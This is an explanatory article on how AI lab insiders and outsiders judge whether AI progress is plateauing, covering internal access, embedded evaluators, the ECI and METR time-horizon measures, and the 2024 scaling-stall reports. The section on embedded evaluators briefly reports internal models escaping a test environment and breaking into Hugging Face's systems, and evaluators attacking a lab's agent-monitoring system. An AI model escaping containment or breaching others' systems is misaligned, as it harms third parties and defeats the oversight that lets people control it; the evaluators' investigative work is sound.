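# What AI lab insiders know and outsiders can see about whether AI progress is plateauing

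## What people inside and outside AI labs can see

For several years, researchers, investors and journalists have argued over whether progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is reaching a plateau, meaning a marked slowdown after a run of fast gains. The argument is mostly about the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies known as frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable of these models. Their employees see training results, internal test scores and unreleased models months before anyone else. Outsiders have to judge progress from released products, published test scores and whatever the companies choose to announce.

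AI lab staff can see what a new model does months before the public can. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. ChatGPT came out during those six months, in November 2022, and ran on an older model. The public therefore formed its first impression of what AI could do, and began arguing about its limits, based on a system that OpenAI had already surpassed.

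### How labs make a model, and what evidence each stage leaves

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, describes how labs usually develop a model. A lab first collects and cleans an immense amount of text, images and other data. It then pretrains the model to predict text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The main evidence this stage produces is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. The people running the job watch the loss fall throughout, but frontier labs seldom published these loss curves before November 2026.

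After pretraining, a model contains a lot of knowledge but is not yet very useful. The lab then trains it on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for completing tasks well. The reward may come from human raters, or from an automatic check that a mathematical answer is right or that a program runs. Developers typically alternate between this training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They collect reward curves and test scores for many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The public usually sees scores for only the final version.

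RL also teaches models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a model tends to do better on hard problems when it is allowed to work for longer. A lab can let its staff use far more computing power per question than a paying customer gets, so staff may see better results than customers do from the same model.

Next, the lab tests the model more formally and lets staff use it, though both often start before training ends. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that Anthropic's employees used the model Claude Mythos widely during the later stages of its development. OpenAI's researchers used the company's coding agent, Codex, to debug the training of its later versions. This use produces logs, code and a lot of opinions. It is the first sign of whether an internal model, meaning one the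 lab has not released, helps with actual work.

When a lab releases a model, it publishes a system card with test results and some basic facts about how the lab trained the model and where it falls short. Outsiders can then run their own tests. Sometimes a lab announces a result without releasing the model behind it. In July 2025, for example, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the public learned of this before anyone outside the lab could try the model.

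### Who sees what, and when

| Group | What they can see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training team | Loss and reward curves, scores of successive checkpoints | While training runs |
| Other lab staff | The internal model as a working tool, and some internal results | Often from late in training |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal data, systems and staff, within an agreed scope | During a stay of days to months |
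| Pre-release testers | A version of the model, through a remote interface | Often shortly before release |
| Government institutes | Whatever models and safeguards the lab agrees to share | Often before release |
| Customers | The released product and their own results with it | From release |
| General public | Announcements, system cards, published scores, press reports and leaks | When somebody publishes |

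An insider, meaning someone employed by a frontier lab who can see its unpublished results, may belong to either of the top two groups, which differ greatly in what they know. An engineer on the pretraining run knows whether the loss is on target, while a colleague in another department may know only that the new model seems good at writing code. Outsiders mostly cannot tell how many people are in each group. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues say labs ought to disclose, among other facts, roughly how many employees can use internal models and how senior they are. So when a lab employee hints online that progress is fast or slow, readers seldom know how much of the evidence that person has seen.

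Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who get access to a lab's internal data or systems under an agreement on what they may publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such arrangements, both small. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The evaluators could not question the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

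Some outside evaluators gained more access to AI labs that autumn, on differing terms. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with limited access that spans training, evaluation and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent on the company's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers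 worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that.

Most of these visits are about misbehaviour. An evaluator looking for deception has no particular reason to study a model's loss curve, and the agreed scope may not include it. An exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of a report that the public has only in redacted form. Even after seeing the redacted material, METR wrote that much of it had several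 plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it.

Pre-release testers see much less. They usually send questions to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and read the answers. Some get unusual versions, such as a model without its safety restrictions or an internal model that the lab has no immediate plan to sell. But until recently, outside testing often covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. Testing one checkpoint can show how capable the model is, but not whether the lab reached that level easily or at several times the expected cost, which is most of what someone asking about a plateau wants to know.

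Government institutes also depend on the labs' cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American AI testing institutes deep access to one component, sharing non-public versions of their safeguards. The officials found ways around these safeguards, and the companies used the findings to fix the weaknesses. Regulators in general are worse placed. They can try out released products, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that they cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what these can do or how the companies use them.

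How long labs will hold models back is uncertain. In the interview study that described GPT-4's six months, half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public release, though the sample is small. The interviewees also named factors that could make it harder to keep models internal, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

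### Four meanings of "plateau"

A person who says that AI has plateaued may mean that training loss is falling more slowly, test scores are rising more slowly, new products no longer feel better, or measured gains don't carry over to real work. Different people have the evidence for each of these claims.

The loss needs some care, because it slows down even when everything goes well. Researchers commonly describe it with a formula of this kind:

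$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the computing power spent on training. $E$ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, since text is never fully predictable, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. If $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, ten times the computing power shrinks the removable part of the loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left. Each step takes ten times as much computing power as the one before and reduces the loss by slightly less, so the curve flattens even when progress is on trend. The loss has plateaued in any meaningful sense only if it is higher than the fitted curve predicted, and only someone who has the curve can check that.

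Test scores are easier to check, but they have a ceiling. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models scored over 90% on a well-known set of undergraduate-level exam questions, leaving later models little room to improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish them. Researchers get around this by combining many tests or adding harder tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. It found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. In this second sense, the public record shows that progress accelerated in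 2024 and 2025 rather than plateaued.

Whether products feel better depends on the user and on what the company decides to sell. Someone who asks easy questions will notice little improvement once a model can answer them all. A lab may also release a smaller, cheaper model while keeping its best one for internal use. A disappointing release is therefore weak evidence about the lab's research, though it is decent evidence about its products.

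AI performance is hardest to measure in real work. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. In one medical study they cite, models with strong benchmark scores still produced unsafe or ambiguous answers during more than 300,000 real interactions. Customers can see such failures in their own offices, perhaps sooner than the lab does, so insiders do not always have the advantage, though they do when the work is AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks reveal a lot about capabilities but cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, which takes evidence from within the companies.

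Two of these can be true while the other two are not. Suppose a lab pretrains a new model with ten times the computing power, and the loss is higher than forecast. The lab then spends heavily on RL for mathematics and programming. Scores in those subjects climb faster than before, and software firms trust the model with longer jobs than they gave its predecessor. A person who uses the chatbot to draft emails notices no change, because the old model already wrote decent emails. The loss and the feel of the product have plateaued, while progress in test scores and real work has sped up. The pretraining researcher and the email writer would say that AI has stalled, and the software firm would say that it has sped up, each accurately describing what they saw.

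The example is invented, but labs did shift their effort in that direction. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements since January 2025 came increasingly from training after pretraining and from using more computing power when models run. They also report that more computing power for pretraining continued to help.

### Both sides acknowledge the gap

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI. They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information about the capabilities and limitations of their systems", with only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They said broad confidentiality agreements kept employees from speaking up. They asked companies to stop enforcing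 agreements that barred criticism over risk and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. All four signatories then working at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee who signed openly.

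The letter was about danger and took no position on whether progress was slowing. But a broad confidentiality agreement also covers news that would worry the company's investors. An employee who had seen a training run fail would have had much the same reasons to keep quiet as one who had seen an alarming success, so silence from inside a lab is poor evidence either way about whether progress is slowing.

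The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same gap from the outside. It attributes gaps in the evidence mainly to a lack of public information about how developers build their systems, and singles out systems that companies use internally and that outsiders neither use nor understand. Outsiders cannot fill these gaps by repeating the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The report and the letter are not wholly independent, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and also endorsed the letter. But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, also opens its case for new public metrics by admitting that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". The company's October announcement on evaluators said this is partly because information about training and computing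 power is commercially sensitive.

Bengio and colleagues also state that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. This is weaker evidence against a plateau than people often assume. A lab whose internal model is six months ahead of its product will stay six months ahead whether progress is fast or slow, but the gap in ability will be smaller if progress is slow. To rule out a slowdown, an insider would have to compare the newest internal model with the one before it. In their report, Bengio and colleagues judged that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

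Four questions apply to any claim that AI has or has not stalled. What could people inside the lab see on the day the claim was made, and which of them could see it? What could people outside see that same day? What did each side say, and in which of the four senses of "plateau"? What came out afterwards, who measured it, and could anyone outside the company check it?

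## Two public measures of AI progress and how soon they would show a plateau

To see whether test scores are still rising, outsiders mostly look at Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both cover released models almost exclusively, so neither can show a slowdown until the affected models reach the public. Outsiders then need results from enough new models to distinguish a change of pace from random variation.

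### How the ECI puts different tests on one scale

A single benchmark can only distinguish between models within a narrow range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Two strong recent models would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Either test would show almost no progress between such models, even if they differed a great deal in ability.

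The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also paid for the work, gets round this by treating each score as the product of a few hidden numbers:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If the slope is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%, and models two, three and four units more capable score 88%, 95% and 98%. The first unit adds 23 percentage points and the fourth adds only 3, so steady progress looks like a plateau on a nearly saturated test.

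The formula is useful because it can compare models that never took the same test. For example, an old model, A, might have taken only an easy test and scored 73%, while a new model, B, took only a hard test and scored 50%. If the easy test's difficulty is set to 0 and both slopes to 1, A's capability is 1. B's capability equals the hard test's difficulty, which is still unknown. It can be found from a third model, M, that took both tests and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. M's easy score puts its capability at 2, and its hard score puts the hard test's difficulty one unit higher, at 3. B's capability is therefore 3.

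| Model | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 3) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 12% (predicted) | 1 |
| M | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| B | 95% (predicted) | 50% | 3 |

A had a higher raw score than B but turns out to be two units less capable. This result depends on the slopes. If the hard test's slope were 2, the same scores would put both its difficulty and B's capability at 2.5, and one linking model is not enough to determine which slope is right. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then estimated all the unknown values together, choosing those that brought predicted scores closest to the 1,324 real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

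The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so the paper sets both using the WinoGrande benchmark. The public index, which Epoch AI launched in October 2025, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

The index can remain useful after any one benchmark is saturated, but it needs a steady supply of hard ones. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest tests were still well beyond the best models. They suspected that this estimate overstated the difficulty, because nearly all the results on those tests came from the flat bottom of the curve. The best score on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch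 declared the tier saturated, which means its scores will stay flat whether or not AI keeps improving.

A single number also doesn't show what each lab concentrates on. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the reverse. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry found in May 2026 that Claude models had scored above their general ECI in software engineering for most generations and below it in mathematics, though the gap in mathematics had shrunk to under a point in two recent models. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A lab that shifted effort from mathematics to programming might therefore seem to slow down on the index while its customers saw faster gains.

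They reply that one number still predicts most scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Anyone who distrusts the choice of benchmarks can also rerun the public code with others.

### How METR turns test results into hours

METR's hours are easier to understand than ECI points but also easier to misread. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) is based on the idea that AI agents have more trouble stringing many steps together than with any single step. If so, the time a task takes a person is a fair guide to how hard it is for an agent.

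METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times. Staff look for runs in which the agent cheated, check whether it had enough computing budget, and fit a logistic curve to the results. In symbols:

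$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how fast the success rate falls each time the task length doubles. For a model with $h$ = 4 hours and $\beta$ = 0.6, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a task of about 48 minutes, 65% on a two-hour task, and 35% on an eight-hour task. People can make the same model look more or less capable by choosing whether to quote four hours or 48 minutes.

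The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. An agent's success rate also varies widely among tasks of similar length, even near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

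METR has reported shorter doubling times as newer models came in:

| Published | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 7 months for 2019–2025, with a possible speed-up to about 4 in 2024 | 3.3 times, or 8 times at the faster pace |
| January 2026 | Still about 7 months for 2019–2025, and about 4 for recent models | 3.3 and 8 times |
| November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

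METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks for the January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

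That is close to the trend. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 46 hours seven months later.

The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, though. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a twelvefold range. At the latest doubling time, a twelvefold improvement takes about 13 months, so the uncertainty about a single model covered more than a year of progress. Cotra blamed the shortage of very long tasks and the lack of measured human times for many of them. In Time Horizon 1.1, people had been timed on only five of the 31 longest tasks. The next month, METR (2026) wrote in a progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, and that longer ones were needed. In May,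 when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but according to its full title, capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The growth rate of time horizons matters more for detecting a plateau than their exact length, and it is less sensitive to errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in those estimates at every step of METR's calculation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR's estimates were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would also be twice as long, and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend could still be wrong if METR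 gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Equal steps on METR's chart may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Progress would seem to speed up as models crossed the easy stretch and then slow down, even if their underlying ability grew at a constant rate.

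That cannot explain the recent pace. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the longest horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 12 hours, all of it beyond the easy stretch. It doubled every two and a half months, or every five months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval.

### How long a slowdown would take to show

An invented index gives a sense of the wait. Suppose that it rises by 15 points a year, close to the ECI's actual pace, and that each model's score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. Labs release four leading models over a year, at months 0, 4, 8 and 12, and an analyst draws the best straight line through their scores. The standard error of the slope, meaning the typical amount by which chance throws it off, is

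$$SE = \frac{3}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{0.556}} \approx 4 \text{ points a year}$$

where $t_i$ are the release dates in years and $\bar t$ is their average. Now suppose that progress halved at the start of the year, to 7.5 points. Allowing two standard errors either way, the analyst could measure anything from slightly below 0 to slightly above 15. The old pace is still just inside that range, so the halving is barely visible after twelve months.

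The next table extends the example, assuming a new model every four months. The last two columns give the expected shortfall from the old pace in standard errors. Analysts usually want at least two standard errors before they take a change seriously.

| Months since the slowdown | Standard error (points a year) | Shortfall if progress halves | Shortfall if progress stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
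| 12 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

A complete stop would show within eight months, while a halving would take more than a year.

The real ECI would show a slowdown somewhat sooner. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI lists 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, about seven a year, and all but one lie within two points of the trend line. With seven releases a year and noise of two points, a halving of the pace of progress would reach two standard errors after eight or nine months. But a list of record-holders leaves out disappointing models, so it looks smoother than the underlying data. Records also become rarer when progress slows, which leaves an analyst with fewer data points for detecting the slowdown.

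Epoch also publishes a band in which it expects the next record-setting model to fall with 90% probability. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 when it was released on June 9, 2026. If progress had stopped there, a new model with the same score would have fallen below the band from mid-September, 14 weeks later. If the rate of progress had halved, new models would have taken about seven months to fall below it. Checking new models against the band is quicker than fitting a new slope because it takes the old trend as given. It is also more prone to false alarms, since about one model in 20 should fall below the band even if nothing has changed.

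Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method could detect an acceleration. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also flagged an acceleration in 38% of simulations with no change, so they recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further. A halving would be harder to detect than a doubling, because at a pace of 15 points a year, doubling adds 15 points a year and halving subtracts only 7.5.

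Outsiders took much longer than two or three months to establish the 2024 speed-up in AI progress. METR suggested in March 2025 that time horizons had begun to grow faster in 2024. Ho and colleagues dated the change in the ECI to April 2024, in a paper published 20 months later. Part of that delay was because nobody had built the index yet.

The time between training and release adds to the wait. A lab's training run might go badly in January and the model come out in July, which is as long a gap as the one before GPT-4's release. Outsiders would then need until at least the following spring to see in the ECI that the pace of progress had halved, more than a year after the training team knew about the bad run.

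### What the measures showed up to late 2026

Neither measure had shown a slowdown by late 2026. In Epoch's September data, the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which are trained to write out their steps before answering. Among models without this training, the record had risen by 6 points a year. The time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The two measures agree closely. By the conversion Ho and colleagues fitted between ability scores and time horizons, 14 ECI points a year corresponds to a doubling time of just under four months. The measures aren't fully independent, since they cover many of the same models and the conversion relies on METR's data.

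The ECI record once stayed flat for almost a year. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this the longest run at the top of the index. Both scores were uncertain by four or five points, so they are consistent with either a real pause or continued growth at 6 points a year. By February 2025 the best model without reasoning training had gained another 11 points, and reasoning models scored higher still.

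A shorter gap occurred in the summer of 2026, when none of the models in Epoch's data released between June 9 and August 13 beat Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 came closest at 161.6, which was inside the expected band, so the gap was not evidence of a slowdown.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested more fully whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. The ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests all jumped when reasoning models arrived, then grew two to three times as fast as before. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The date of the speed-up is also uncertain, because Ho and colleagues put it some months before the first reasoning models, and models without reasoning training did improve faster from the spring of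 2024.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that progress didn't accelerate because labs had not trained their models for such conditions, though Epoch also had only about a year of earlier results to compare with.

This exception matters because the measures that sped up all depend heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can grade such work, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning and cheap to test. Progress could have stalled in work that is harder to grade without either main measure showing it. Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to this harder-to-grade work.

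METR similarly concedes that its own tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. Its human times reflect how long a new hire or contractor would need, and someone who already knew the project would be faster. Agents also do considerably worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR defends its measure by saying it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that extrapolated horizons are dozens of times longer than those OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work.

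METR's November 2026 update tried to test some of the tasks its measure had left out. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that AI is weak at some tasks that need judgement. They don't show a plateau, because that would require running the same tests on several generations of models.

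METR's chart can show that no slowdown had arrived by a given date, but it gives little indication of whether one is close. METR says it has not fitted an S-shaped curve to its horizons because it has seen no sign of them slowing, and the early part of such a curve looks just like exponential growth. Small differences in the data would then produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Whether progress is slowing also depends on how it is measured. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Suppose the time horizon went from 40 hours to 80 and then to 120 in successive years. Progress would be steady in hours, but it would slow sharply on METR's chart, which counts doublings, and would probably look like the start of a plateau on the ECI.

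Which models are included matters as much as which scale is used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos on an otherwise unchanged trend, but that with unreleased models included, progress on AECI, the company's own version of the ECI, is about 1.9 times as fast as before.

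## The reports of late 2024 that scaling had stalled

Outsiders rarely learn how an unreleased model has turned out until the lab chooses to tell them, but in November 2024 they learned from leaks. Within five days, three news organisations reported that new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had improved less than staff had hoped, and many readers concluded that AI progress had stalled.

### What the sources said and what they could see

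The Information, a subscription news site, published the first report, about an OpenAI model code-named Orion. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) summarised it on November 9, and Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes its main passages. In May, Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he expected Orion, then in training, to be significantly better than the last flagship model. Employees who had since used or tested Orion said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.

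On November 11, Reuters' *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024) reported Ilya Sutskever's view that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Readers took this seriously because he had co-founded OpenAI and had argued early on that larger models would keep getting better. Two days later, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV confirmed the disappointment over Orion and described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic.

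All three reports relied on unnamed people, and some of the claims came from only one of them:

| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| Orion was a smaller step forward than GPT-4 had been | "Some" OpenAI employees who had used or tested it (The Information); two people familiar with the matter (Bloomberg) |
| Orion might be no better than earlier models at coding | One OpenAI employee (The Information) |
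| Google's next Gemini model fell short of internal expectations | Three people (Bloomberg) |
| Claude 3.5 Opus beat the older Opus on tests, but by too little for its size and cost | One person (Bloomberg) |
| Major labs had met delays and disappointing results in trying to beat GPT-4 | Three people (Reuters) |

People who had tried Orion could judge how useful it was, but they may not have known its pretraining loss. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg gave a figure, so readers could not tell whether the loss was worse than forecast or the model had only fallen short of people's hopes. Orion was also unfinished. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had completed an initial round of training in September and was still refining the model in November.

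Sutskever had left OpenAI earlier that year, before Orion's initial training ended, and by June was running a new company, Safe Superintelligence. The word "plateaued" comes from Reuters' paraphrase of him. In the remarks Reuters quoted directly, he said that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that everyone was now "looking for the next thing".

Outsiders had almost no way to check these reports. In October, some had noticed that Anthropic no longer listed Claude 3.5 Opus as coming soon on its website. Anthropic called the change a marketing decision.

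### Why a larger training run could disappoint

The reports were about the gains from larger pretraining runs. In 2020, OpenAI researchers documented that loss falls predictably as these runs grow, and such regularities became known as scaling laws. A new model's loss can match the predicted value while the model is still not useful enough to justify its price. Bloomberg's source on Claude 3.5 Opus seemed to be describing poor value for money.

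Even a training run that went to plan would have looked like a smaller advance than GPT-4. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told TIME that GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much computing power as GPT-3. In the first section's example, a tenfold increase shrank the removable part of the loss by about 11%, so a hundredfold increase would shrink it by about 21%. If Orion used ten times GPT-4's computing power, staff should have expected about half the reduction in loss that GPT-4 had brought. Another hundredfold increase would have needed up to a million specialised chips, more than any known cluster had. Yet Sevilla's conversations with people at OpenAI and Anthropic gave him the impression that they had expected AI to be writing PhD theses already.

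By the same arithmetic, a model can catch up with its predecessor early in training and still finish only slightly ahead. Gülen (2024), in *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges*, wrote that Orion had matched GPT-4 after only 20% of its training, which seemed to contradict the reports. Finishing the training would multiply the computing power used by five, which by the formula shrinks the removable loss by only another 8% or so.

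Labs did have trouble finding enough good data, though. A scaling law of this kind holds only if the lab adds good data along with computing power, and two of Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a shortage of code to train on.

A slowdown in pretraining gains would not necessarily slow AI progress as a whole. Pretraining is only one part of developing a model, as the think tank CFG pointed out in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*. Test scores can keep rising because of what a lab does after pretraining.

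### The denials

OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters or Bloomberg. But an OpenAI employee wrote on November 10 that traditional scaling laws were "absolutely still a thing", in a post that Marketing AI Institute reproduced. On November 14 Altman posted "There is no wall", without elaborating, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, was more careful. In a podcast released on November 11, he called the laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain they would. He said Anthropic still planned to release Claude 3.5 Opus but would not say when. An Anthropic spokesperson told TIME that "we haven't seen any signs of deviations from scaling laws".

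Anthropic's statement was the only denial specific enough to be true or false. It is also compatible with Bloomberg's report, since a model can follow the scaling law for loss and still be too expensive for what it does. Altman's four words could have meant that pretraining was going well, or that OpenAI had found another way to make progress.

In the same week as the reports, an experimental version of Google's Gemini went to the top of a closely watched public ranking, above OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outsiders could check the ranking, but they couldn't tell from it whether the model had met Google's own expectations.

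The executives could see more than most of their staff, but they also had more to lose if scaling had stalled. Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars, and Amodei had said that if it could not produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company". Sutskever had the opposite interest, because his start-up had less money and computing power than its rivals and would benefit if scale mattered less. Platformer wrote that many people at Anthropic would probably welcome a slowdown and say so if they saw one. But the open letter of June 2024 gives some reason to doubt that they were free to say so.

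### Reasoning models

OpenAI had already begun to improve its models in another way. In September 2024 it released a preview of o1, a reasoning model trained with RL. Staff reportedly called it "GPT-4o with reasoning", which, TIME noted, suggests that the underlying model was about the size of GPT-4. If so, little of o1's improvement came from larger pretraining runs, so it wasn't evidence about whether those runs still produced better models.

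Outsiders could use the preview and see where it was better. In their essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor reported big improvements in mathematics, physics and law-school admission tests, smaller ones in subjects such as biology, and almost none in English.

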